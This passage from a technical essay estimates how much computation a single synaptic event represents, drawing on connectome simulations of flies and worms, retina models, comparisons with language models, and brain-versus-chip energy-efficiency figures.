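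Neuropeptides are also released rarely. Carlsmith cites Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig, who estimated that a nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one vesicle of peptide. If simulating the release took 1,000 FLOPs, the average would be 2.5 FLOPs per spike. Leng and Ludwig's figure comes from the back of the pituitary gland, where neurons release hormones into the blood, so it may not hold for peptides in the cortex.

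A rough calculation for the whole brain gives a similar answer. Suppose a program divides the brain's 1.2 litres into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide and tracks 100 chemicals in each. At ten FLOPs per chemical and ten updates a second, this takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 0.12 FLOPs per event at 10¹⁴ events per second. The program also has to compute how the neurons respond. If 50 peptides each influenced ten properties of a neuron, updating those properties ten times a second would add ten FLOPs per event for a neuron that receives 1,000 events per second. The figure of 0.12 depends heavily on the size of the cubes. If concentrations mattered at a hundredth of a millimetre, there would be 1,000 times as many cubes, and tracking the chemicals would take 120 FLOPs per event.

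Eve Marder, who has spent much of her career on a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, is sceptical of the usual separation between slow and fast processes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020*, she says that modellers often set a neuromodulator to one level, treat the circuit as fixed, and simulate only the fast activity. But the circuit is never fixed on the slow timescale. Fast activity changes the slow processes, which in turn change what the fast ones can do. The region a neuromodulator reaches isn't fixed either, because a larger release travels further.

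*In silico investigation of the puzzling dopamine effects on excitability* describes a simulated hippocampal neuron in which dopamine, a slow signal, changes the effect of fast ones. Spikes travelling back from the cell body raised the voltage enough for spike-timing plasticity in 59.1% of the dendrite between 50 and 400 micrometres away. With a low level of dopamine, this fell to 12%. The same pair of spikes could therefore strengthen a synapse or leave it unchanged, depending on the dopamine level.

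Marder's objection is a good reason to include slow processes, but a program can do so without updating them every millisecond. It can recalculate the dopamine level every 100 milliseconds, use the latest value to simulate the fast activity, and let that activity affect the next value. Her claim that neurons may need many overlapping types of ion channel to move smoothly from one state to another, as when an animal goes from a walk to a run, could add more computation than the slow processes do. A model with three types instead of eight can jump abruptly or break down. If brains depend on those smooth transitions, the simplest firing models would be inadequate, and each neuron would take more computation to simulate.

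Recent work on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, suggests that the picture of peptides as slow and imprecise is too simple. In 2023, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues combined data on which neurons make each peptide with data on which neurons have receptors for it. The resulting map of possible connections is much denser than the map of the worm's synapses. The same year, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the synapses, and some that depended on peptide-carrying vesicles arrived in less than a second.

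A dense map doesn't necessarily require a lot of computation. A thousand neurons have about a million possible connections between pairs, but if they communicate through 50 peptides, a program needs only 50,000 numbers for what each neuron releases and another 50,000 for how each one responds. The sub-second signals could require more computation, because a program would have to update its peptides more often if human brains have many of these signals. Marblestone also told Open Philanthropy that he couldn't rule out that so many interacting peptides would require a lot of computation, even if they interact slowly.

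### Glia

About half of the brain's cells are glia, which don't normally fire spikes. Some clearly do more than support neurons, the role biologists long assigned them. Astrocytes, star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses, can detect the activity of a single synapse and respond to nearby neurons in about a tenth of a second. They also influence how synapses change. Yu Mu and colleagues found in 2019 that astrocytes in young zebrafish track how often the fish's attempts to swim have failed, and eventually make it give up.

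One paper that Carlsmith cites estimates that a human astrocyte covers about two million synapses. This can't be the average unless a great many astrocytes share each synapse. Astrocytes make up 20 to 40% of glia, so the brain has at least 17 billion of them. At two million synapses each, their combined total would be more than 30 times the highest estimate of the number of synapses in the whole brain.

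Zador thinks that glia are unlikely to matter for computation. Kording would allow a factor of two for them, which he considers negligible compared with the other uncertainties. Glia also use very little energy. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much as a neuron. If glia did most of the brain's computing with so little energy, it would be odd for the brain to have evolved neurons that use so much.

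If each glial cell needed as much computation as an Izhikevich model neuron, glia would add about 11 FLOPs per event at 10¹⁴ events per second. Most known glial signals take seconds, so ten updates a second would probably be enough and would add only 0.1 FLOPs per event.

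## Do simple synapse models reproduce real circuits and tasks?

Modeling peptides, dendrites and glia could add FLOPs to a simulation, but counting those FLOPs doesn't show whether a circuit needs these mechanisms to work. One way to find out is to simulate a circuit without them, using only one weight per connection. If that is enough, the simulated circuit should behave like the real one.

This test requires a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The most complete ones are of the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans*. A connectome gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, but not how strong they are or how quickly each neuron responds, so modellers have to assume the strengths and response speeds or fit them to data.

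### A fly brain with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. When neuron j fires, the input g to each neuron i that it contacts changes by a fixed weight:

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ

wⱼᵢ = ±(number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

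The sign is positive if neuron j is excitatory and negative if inhibitory. Between spikes, g decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. This is the one-addition model with a single shared current per neuron. It takes slightly less than one addition per synaptic event, because one addition covers all the synapses between two neurons.

The researchers took every constant from earlier work except the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated and silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, and 91% of the 164 predictions were right.

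Many of those predictions were easy. In the largest experiment, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. Of the 95 types for which the model predicted no movement, 4 caused it. The model was right about 95% of the types, but predicting no movement every time would have been right about 87%. On the other experiments, the model's overall accuracy is 84%.

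Its success with less obvious predictions is more impressive. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The pattern of weights also mattered. Sugar activated the motor neuron in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with shuffled weights.

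Some of the failures have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no such effect in the model. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. Another type, Usnea, seems to need a neuropeptide, and the model doesn't include neuropeptides.

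Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Their results are good evidence that a model with one weight per connection often predicts which neurons take part in a simple behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about exact rates and spike times, where modelling synapses and dendrites in detail would probably make the most difference.

### The same constants in a larger network

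*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) used the same constants, unadjusted, for 172,433 neurons in another fly's brain and nerve cord. It tested 15 pathways with known functions against success criteria set in advance, and seven passed. For example, sugar drove the feeding motor neuron, and bitter tastes suppressed it. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of the synapses on its target.

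The model initially failed on the other pathways because it lacked gap junctions and background activity. A large neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump couldn't activate the jump's motor neuron, because the real connection relies on gap junctions and the connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity on one side of the body, but the model had no activity to reduce. The reduction appeared when the model received random background input, though for one of these neurons it fell just short of the threshold set in advance.

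The model's sense of smell was less realistic. Each odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells, versus 5 to 10% in a real fly. Cutting one class of connections to 15% of its strength brought the model close to the real range. In a real fly, the cells that make these connections excite others largely through electrical synapses, but the model had treated all their chemical synapses as fully excitatory.

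Fixing these problems wouldn't take many FLOPs. Changing a weight or a sign adds none to the running simulation. Simulating a gap junction takes about four FLOPs per tick: one to find the voltage difference, one to multiply it by the conductance and one to update each of the two neurons. If every neuron had ten gap junctions, each shared with another neuron, simulating them in one-millisecond ticks would add 20,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 20 FLOPs per event at 1,000 events per second. That is more than the synapses need, but far less than 1,000 FLOPs per event.

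Minnick and colleagues also connected the network to a simulated fly body and released it in arenas with 32 odour sources. The fly reached 95% of them, compared with 18% for a network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners. However, a hand-written rule worked out which way to turn from the difference in odour between left and right, and the network mainly supplied a number for how attractive the odour was, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. When the researchers removed the brain region that produces this number, the fly found none of the sources in a test arena, but it found all of them again once the number was set by hand.

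The model could also learn to associate an odour with a dopamine signal, but only in the version with the corrected smell response. A simple rule weakened certain synapses when the dopamine signal arrived. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. In the unadjusted network, however, the dopamine signal had nearly the same effect without the odour, so the flies hadn't learned the association.

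### Fitting the unknown numbers

If a simulation fails, its synapses may be too simple, or its parameters may be wrong. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the simple synapses and fitting the parameters. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this for the fly's motion-detecting circuits in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. All connections between the same two types have the same strength per synapse, which leaves only 734 parameters to fit.

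The researchers set these numbers by training the model to detect motion in scenes from an animated film, not by fitting them to recordings of neurons. They then compared the model's neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 versions and looked most closely at the ten that did best on the task. Together, those ten correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more strongly to light or dark for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. The ten versions also identified the two families of neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion.

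Even random constants gave good predictions about light and dark, so most of that success came from the wiring and the signs of the connections. Predicting directions required training, and the trained models still gave different answers. For a cell type that prefers upward motion, some predicted an upward preference, some downward and some none. The average errors of these three groups on the training task differed by only about 1%, so the wiring and the task together didn't fully determine how the circuit works.

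Many of these neurons don't fire spikes, so the model uses graded signals and recalculates every connection at each time step. It therefore tests whether one weight per connection is enough, but not how many FLOPs a spike is worth.

Wiring predicts finer details less well. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, measured the responses of 91 types of visual neuron in the fly. The wiring predicted well which orientations a neuron preferred, but predicted poorly how much of the visual field it responded to. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Clandinin compares these simulations to a pointillist painting, in which the overall picture is recognisable but the individual dots shouldn't be trusted.

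Fitting also makes a test easier to pass. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into a trained controller for a simulated body. But Minnick and colleagues mention an experiment in which a worm's connectome, connected to a fly's body through a trained decoder, made the body walk like a fly. If the trained part is flexible enough, good behaviour provides little evidence about the wiring and even less about the synapses.

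### The worm that resists simulation

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986, so it ought to be the easiest animal to simulate. Yet one of the leading simulations of its brain and body includes only 136 of those neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes this simulation as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital copy of the whole nervous system.

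*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The recordings revealed the worm's fast peptide signals and differed from what models based on anatomy predicted.

This could be because the models lack important operations, such as peptide signalling, or because nobody has measured the strengths and time constants they need. Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues tested this by fitting a model to part of the recordings and using it to predict the rest. Signals in the model could travel only along the worm's real connections. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the model predicted responses even between neurons with no direct connection, and it did poorly with a scrambled connectome or none.

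Missing measurements therefore seem to explain much of the difficulty in modeling the worm. They probably don't explain all of it, because a model can fit the data even if it leaves out an operation the worm uses. For example, if a peptide carries a signal from one neuron to another, fitting can produce a similar result by strengthening a path through a third neuron. In worms that couldn't release peptides normally, responses were weaker between the pairs of neurons most likely to communicate by peptide.

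Even a perfect simulation of the worm wouldn't settle the number of FLOPs per spike, because most of its neurons communicate with graded voltages.

### Two results from the retina

The retina allows a stricter test because researchers can show it the same images repeatedly and measure how much a cell's response varies. This variation limits how well any model can predict the response.

In 2005, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues modelled primate retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain. Their model filtered the incoming light and passed the result to a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with added noise. It accurately reproduced the timing of the cells' spikes in response to new patterns of random flicker, and how much the responses varied between repetitions.

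The retina's responses to natural scenes are harder to predict. In 2016, Lane McIntosh and colleagues found that a single filter followed by a nonlinearity predicted them much less accurately than a deep network, which came close to the limit set by the cells' own variability. Carlsmith notes that some estimates based on deep networks of this kind imply a higher figure for the brain's total computation, but he gives them very little weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

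The network needs several layers because it starts from the image and has to reproduce the processing of all the layers of cells between the incoming light and the ganglion cell. Its depth therefore doesn't show that the retina's synapses are complicated. Each unit just adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinearity. In 2023, the same group reported that some units in the middle of such a network behaved much like real cells that they had recorded separately and hadn't used in the fitting. The deep network uses more than one FLOP per event, mainly because it recalculates every unit for each frame.

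### Easy circuits

These successes may not be typical. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter that most published models had predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because its sensory inputs and motor outputs were inside the part of the fly they had mapped. Taste signals also cross only a few synapses before they reach a muscle, so small errors have few chances to build up.

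A better test is to look for a circuit that nobody has found yet. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) tried this for walking in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*. They modelled the firing rates of 4,604 neurons that control the front legs. They drew the unknown constants at random from plausible ranges, rather than fitting them, and repeated the simulation many times.

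Steady input from a neuron known to start walking made the simulated motor neurons fire rhythmically. The researchers then removed neurons one by one for as long as the rhythm continued. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons remained between the input and the motor neurons. The model also predicted that a different type of neuron would cause rhythmic leg movements, and the researchers confirmed this in living flies.

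However, the simulation failed to coordinate the left and right legs. A second team traced connections instead of simulating them, and found a five-neuron circuit that shares only one neuron with Tuthill's three-neuron circuit. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, this circuit also inhibits its counterpart on the opposite side, which could explain how the legs alternate. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) retested the three-neuron circuit with 32 new sets of random constants, and it worked every time. But this test was also a simulation, so it can't show whether a real fly uses the circuit.

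The choice of animal creates another bias. Lappalainen and colleagues could treat most neurons as a single compartment because many neurons in that part of the fly are small. The case for hundreds or thousands of FLOPs per event rests largely on the dendrites of large cortical neurons. A fly simulation that works without modeling dendrites is therefore only weak evidence that a simulation of a human brain could omit them too.

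### What AI systems need for the same tasks

Another check is to count the FLOPs a computer needs for tasks that people also do, without considering the brain's circuits. Carlsmith tried this with vision, comparing parts of the visual cortex with image-recognition programs. He took the result as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain isn't much too low. One difficulty was that nobody knows everything the visual cortex does.

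Language models now allow a similar check on a much wider range of tasks. They write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a model uses about two FLOPs per active parameter, meaning each weight that it actually uses for that token. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. At 50 tokens a second, it uses

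2 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 50 = 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

That is 0.03 FLOPs for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. The model also uses computation to process earlier text, which can multiply the total several times when the text is very long.

Comparing the model and a person per task is fairer than comparing them per second, because they work at different speeds. Kimi K2.5 can solve about three quarters of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. If it writes 100,000 tokens to fix a bug that would take a programmer an hour, it uses about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, while the programmer's brain has 3.6 × 10¹⁷ synaptic events. That is about 0.02 FLOPs per synaptic event.

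If the job required 1,000 FLOPs for every synaptic event in the programmer's brain, any program would need at least 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to do it. That is over 50,000 times as many as the model uses to do it, which is strong evidence against such a high requirement for this kind of task.

The programmer's brain also handles vision, breathing and balance, so some of its synaptic events may not help fix the fault. Even if only 1% of them help, the model uses about 2 FLOPs for each one that does, still far below 1,000.

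Learning is a more serious objection, because a brain learns with the same synaptic events it uses to think, while the model did nearly all its learning beforehand. Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs at six FLOPs per active parameter per token. A brain has about 10²³ synaptic events in 30 years, so training used around 60 FLOPs for every synaptic event in those 30 years. We therefore can't use the low figure for running the model to rule out a much higher one for learning. The 60 FLOPs isn't an estimate of what human learning requires, though, because the model read far more text than any person could.

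The comparison also covers only tasks that the model can do, and it doesn't show what synapses do. The model may fix the fault in a way that no brain does, just as a light sensor can replace the neuron that detects flashes but work differently.

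## How the choice changes efficiency comparisons

People often want a FLOP figure for the brain so that they can compare its energy use with a computer's. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, while a single AI chip can use several hundred watts or more. A fair comparison also has to allow for how much each of them does with a joule. For the brain, the usual formula is

brain operations per joule = FLOPs per event × events per second ÷ watts

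The result is proportional to the FLOPs per event, which is the number in dispute.

Most comparisons count one synaptic transmission as one operation. In *More than MACs*, Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp of Argonne National Laboratory multiplies 0.7 spikes per second by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ events per second. Dividing by the brain's power use of 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Olin-Ammentorp compares this with 170 AI accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approach or exceed that figure. If chips keep improving at the same pace, a digital multiplication could take no more energy than a synaptic event within about ten years.

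Chips released since that survey make the comparison closer. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that the company's 2026 Maia 200 accelerator performs over 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 4 bits and uses up to 750 watts. A table in heise's *Microsoft Azure* also lists about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. Dividing by 750 watts gives 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs per joule at 4 bits, 6.8 × 10¹² at 8 bits and 1.7 × 10¹² at 16 bits.

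The next table compares this chip with a brain with 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. The last three columns give the brain's FLOPs per joule divided by the chip's, so a number above one means the brain is more efficient.

| FLOPs per event | Brain FLOPs per joule | Brain ÷ chip at 4 bits | Brain ÷ chip at 8 bits | Brain ÷ chip at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
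| 1 | 5 × 10¹² | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 37 | 74 | 300 |
| 16 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 6 million | 12 million | 47 million |

With one FLOP per event, whether the brain or the chip is more efficient depends on the precision of the chip's arithmetic. Someone who thinks that many neurons carry the same signal might choose 0.01 FLOPs, which would make the chip up to 270 times more efficient than the brain. At 100 FLOPs, Carlsmith's high-end budget for synaptic transmission, the brain is dozens or hundreds of times more efficient than the chip. The figure of 16 million comes from the seven-layer network that imitates one cortical neuron.

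The 16 million can't be arithmetic that the brain performs, at least not in the way chips do it. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives the most bits that can be erased per joule as about 3.5 × 10²⁰ at 27°C. A brain that performed 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per joule could therefore erase only about four bits per FLOP. An ordinary 8-bit addition erases roughly eight, because it turns two 8-bit numbers into one.

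### The break-even value

Setting the brain's FLOPs per joule equal to the chip's gives the number of FLOPs per event at which they are equally efficient:

break-even FLOPs per event = chip FLOPs per joule × 20 watts ÷ events per second

For a chip that performs 10¹³ FLOPs per joule, the break-even value is 2 × 10¹⁴ divided by the number of events per second. Olin-Ammentorp's range of event rates gives about 0.3 to 3. Carlsmith's wider range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second, gives 0.2 to 20.

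These values are in the middle of the disputed range. Suppose two people agree on every fact about the brain and the chip, including a rate of 10¹⁴ events per second, so the break-even value is 2. One counts only an addition at each synapse and concludes that the chip is twice as efficient as the brain. The other also counts the FLOPs needed to compute whether an Izhikevich neuron fires, which brings the total to about 12 per event, and concludes that the brain is six times as efficient as the chip.

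The break-even value also rises as chips improve. The supercomputer El Capitan sustains 5.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per joule at 64 bits, according to Sharma, so its break-even value is 0.01 at 10¹⁴ events per second. The V100 of 2017 uses about 300 watts, which gives a break-even value of 0.08 at 16 bits. For the Maia 200, it is 0.3 at 16 bits, 1.4 at 8 bits and 2.7 at 4 bits. If one event is worth one FLOP, the brain is 12 times as efficient as a V100 but less than half as efficient as a Maia 200 at 4 bits. The change comes partly from better engineering and partly from using fewer bits per number.

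### Totals built on different multipliers

Published totals for the brain differ for the same reason. Carlsmith describes the assumptions behind two estimates that count more than one FLOP per event. Sarpeshkar assumed about 50 FLOPs per event, mostly to model the shape of the synaptic current, and got 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. In 2005, Kurzweil assumed 1,000 calculations per event, to account for interactions between inputs in the dendrites, and got 10¹⁹ per second. He meant this as an upper bound for simulating a person's mind closely enough to preserve their personality.

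The highest widely quoted total, about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, comes from Dettmers (2015), *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*. He based it on a step-by-step comparison of a neuron's processing with a convolutional network, an artificial network that applies the same small filters across its whole input, and concluded that the two are very similar. At 10¹⁴ events per second, his total is 10 million FLOPs per event, close to the figure for the seven-layer imitation. Dettmers used his estimate to argue that runaway progress in AI is unlikely this century. A reply on the Alignment Forum, *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, disputes how he derived the total. In a December 2025 note, its writer withdrew support for many details in the reply's opening section but was more confident than ever in the part about the estimate.

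Sharma adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the middle of a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and treats it as a rough unit for comparison. This works out to 100 FLOPs per event at 10¹⁴ events per second, or 10 FLOPs per event at 10¹⁵.

| Estimate | FLOPs per event | Events per second | Total FLOP/s | FLOPs per joule at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One addition per event | 1 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹³ |
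| Sharma | 10 to 100, implied | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Sarpeshkar | about 50 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 1,000 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Dettmers | 10 million, implied | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

FLOPs per event explain only part of the differences between the estimates. Kurzweil's total is about 170 times Sarpeshkar's because he assumes 20 times as many FLOPs per event and about eight times as many events per second. If both had used 10¹⁴ events per second, Sarpeshkar's total would be 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and Kurzweil's would be 10¹⁷.

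The choice matters most when people use the brain as a unit of computing power. Sharma estimates that the world's data centres could perform 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s of AI work in 2024. That capacity equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brains at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, 18 million to 110 million at one FLOP per event and 10¹⁴ events per second, and 2 to 11 using Dettmers's total.

Sharma also concludes that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as AI hardware in real use, and that it is still ahead after a decade of progress in hardware. However, Sharma reaches this conclusion by dividing an assumed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 20 watts, not by measuring a brain and a chip on the same task. Assuming one FLOP per event, 10¹⁴ events per second and the same hardware efficiency, the brain would be only five times as efficient.

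### Ratings, watts and skipped zeros

That figure for hardware, 10¹² FLOPs per joule, is well below what chipmakers advertise. Sharma chose it because chips in real use spend time waiting for data, and because memory, networks and cooling also use energy. The Maia 200's ratings, by contrast, are peak figures for the chip alone. Its power is also uncertain. Microsoft gives 750 watts, but heise lists an estimated 880, and the higher figure would lower all three efficiencies by about 15%.

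Comparing a chip's peak rating with the brain's figure is odd because the peak rating assumes that every arithmetic circuit is busy, whereas the brain's figure is the average number of events in normal activity. Nobody quotes a peak figure for the brain, although neurons that average less than one spike a second can briefly fire a hundred times faster. The brain couldn't power them all at that rate. A comparison of averages would use something like Sharma's 10¹² for the chip, which lowers the break-even value to 0.2 FLOPs per event at 10¹⁴ events per second.

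Skipped multiplications cause a similar mismatch. Sharma lists Nvidia's R200, another 2026 chip, at about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOPs per joule at 4 bits, nearly twice the Maia 200's figure. But this is a "sparse" rating, which includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Event counting excludes the brain's silent synapses, while time-step counting includes them and would give the brain 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per joule. That is 200 times the R200's rating, whereas event counting at one FLOP per event gives a fifth of that rating. Either rule is reasonable if it applies to both the chip and the brain.

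Efficiency comparisons also depend on which watts we count. In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex uses about 3.5 watts for communication and only 0.1 watts for computation. They measured a neuron's computation in bits instead of FLOPs, and they counted both spikes and the release of transmitter as communication.

Dividing by 0.1 watts instead of 20 would make the brain look 200 times as efficient without any new evidence about synapses. A fair comparison with the 0.1-watt figure would count only a chip's arithmetic circuits, without their memory or wiring. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites 20 femtojoules for a 32-bit addition, or 5 × 10¹³ additions per joule. That is about 30 times as many operations per joule as the Maia 200 chip as a whole performs at 16 bits, even though 32-bit numbers are twice as long.

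Sharma supports the 10¹⁶ total by citing Levy and Calvert as a reason to adjust a count of synaptic events for the energy spent on communication. It isn't clear how this adjustment would work, because the share of energy spent on communication doesn't change the number of events or how much arithmetic each one is worth. Levy and Calvert's result seems more relevant to whether FLOPs are the right unit. If releasing transmitter is communication, a synaptic event is largely the delivery of a message, which FLOPs don't measure.

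### Counting messages instead

AI Impacts avoids the question of FLOPs per event by comparing brains and computers on communication. The Graph 500 benchmark tests this in supercomputers by having them search a huge random network of nodes and links. A machine's score is the number of links it follows per second, known as traversed edges per second. If neurons are the nodes and synapses the links, every synaptic event is one traversed edge.

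When AI Impacts compared computers with the brain, the supercomputer Sequoia held the computer record of 2.3 × 10¹³ traversed edges per second, set in 2014. That is just above the bottom of AI Impacts' range for the brain, 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴. At the prices of the time, matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

The difference in energy efficiency is much larger. Sequoia used about 8 megawatts, so it followed around 3 million links per joule, while the brain's estimated range is 0.9 trillion to 32 trillion. By this measure the brain was at least 300,000 times as efficient as Sequoia. The gap is smaller now because computers have improved a great deal since 2014, but counting each synaptic event as one FLOP would have given a far smaller gap even then. Sequoia could perform about 2 billion FLOPs per joule, so at 10¹⁴ events per second the brain would have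 been about 2,500 times as efficient.

The comparison still assumes that a computer following a link does the same job as a spike crossing a synapse. AI Impacts points out several differences. A node in the benchmark has 32 links on average, while a neuron has thousands. The benchmark's links can lead anywhere, which makes them hard to follow quickly, whereas many of the brain's connections are short. A spike's exact timing might also let it carry more information than a followed link, although one author expected this to change the comparison by less than a factor of two. Finally, a computer can search any network its user supplies, while a brain can only send spikes through its own.

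AI Impacts also converted its result into FLOP/s. Among eight supercomputers, the typical machine followed 1.9 billion links per second for every trillion FLOP/s it could perform, or one link for every 530 FLOPs. Applying this ratio to the brain gives 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The conversion brings back the multiplier that the method was supposed to avoid, here 530 FLOPs per event, a figure that depends on how engineers designed the eight supercomputers. If those machines had twice the arithmetic capacity and the same communication capacity, the estimate for the brain would double.

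### Synaptic operations on brain-inspired chips

Engineers make the same choice when they design neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain. These chips usually run networks of spiking units, and the standard measure of their work is the synaptic operation. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, define the total for one input as

synaptic operations = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

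where sₖ is the number of spikes that neuron k fires and cₖ is the number of connections leading out of it. A synaptic operation is therefore a synaptic event in an artificial network. A designer can calculate a conventional network's FLOPs from its layout, but the number of synaptic operations depends on how often the neurons fire. Xie and colleagues wanted to shrink spiking networks to a target number of synaptic operations, and had to estimate the number statistically because it changed each time they retrained a network.

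To compare a spiking network with a conventional one, researchers multiply each network's operations by an amount of energy per operation. Zhang and Nurmikko (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction*, did this for a spiking network that reconstructs what a mouse's retina was shown from the spikes of more than a thousand of its cells. They allowed 0.9 picojoules for a synaptic operation and 4.6 for a multiply-accumulate in a conventional network of the same design. (A picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules.) The spiking network used 5 billion synaptic operations per sample, and the conventional one would need 68 billion multiply-accumulates:

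spiking: 5 × 10⁹ × 0.9 picojoules = 4.5 millijoules

conventional: 6.8 × 10¹⁰ × 4.6 picojoules ≈ 310 millijoules

The spiking network therefore seems to use about 70 times less energy. Zhang and Nurmikko split this into a factor of 13.6 from fewer operations and a factor of 5.1 from the lower energy assigned to each one. The factor of 5.1 comes from counting each synaptic transmission as one addition, which leaves out the multiplication and its 3.7 picojoules. This is fair for an artificial network that works that way, but it is an assumption about the hardware, not a measurement of either network.

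Zhang and Nurmikko regard the 13.6 as the more reliable factor, because it doesn't depend on how the chip is made. Even that factor applies only if the conventional network performs every multiplication, including those by zero. On a chip that skips zeros, the difference would be smaller.

Other researchers assume a much larger difference per operation. In *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted conventional networks that control simulated robots into spiking networks. They assumed 12.5 picojoules per FLOP and 0.077 picojoules per synaptic operation. The spiking networks are therefore assumed to use about 160 times less energy per operation, before accounting for how many operations each network performs.

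In one of their comparisons, the conventional network used 45 million FLOPs and the spiking network used 212 million synaptic operations, nearly five times as many. By their energy figures, the spiking network still used only 16 microjoules, about 1/35 as much as the conventional network's 567. With Zhang and Nurmikko's figures, the spiking network would use 191 microjoules, and the conventional one would use 104 if each multiply-accumulate counts as two FLOPs. The spiking network would then use almost twice as much energy as the conventional one. Another version of the spiking network, whose neurons have several thresholds, needed only 27 million synaptic operations and would still use less energy than the conventional network.

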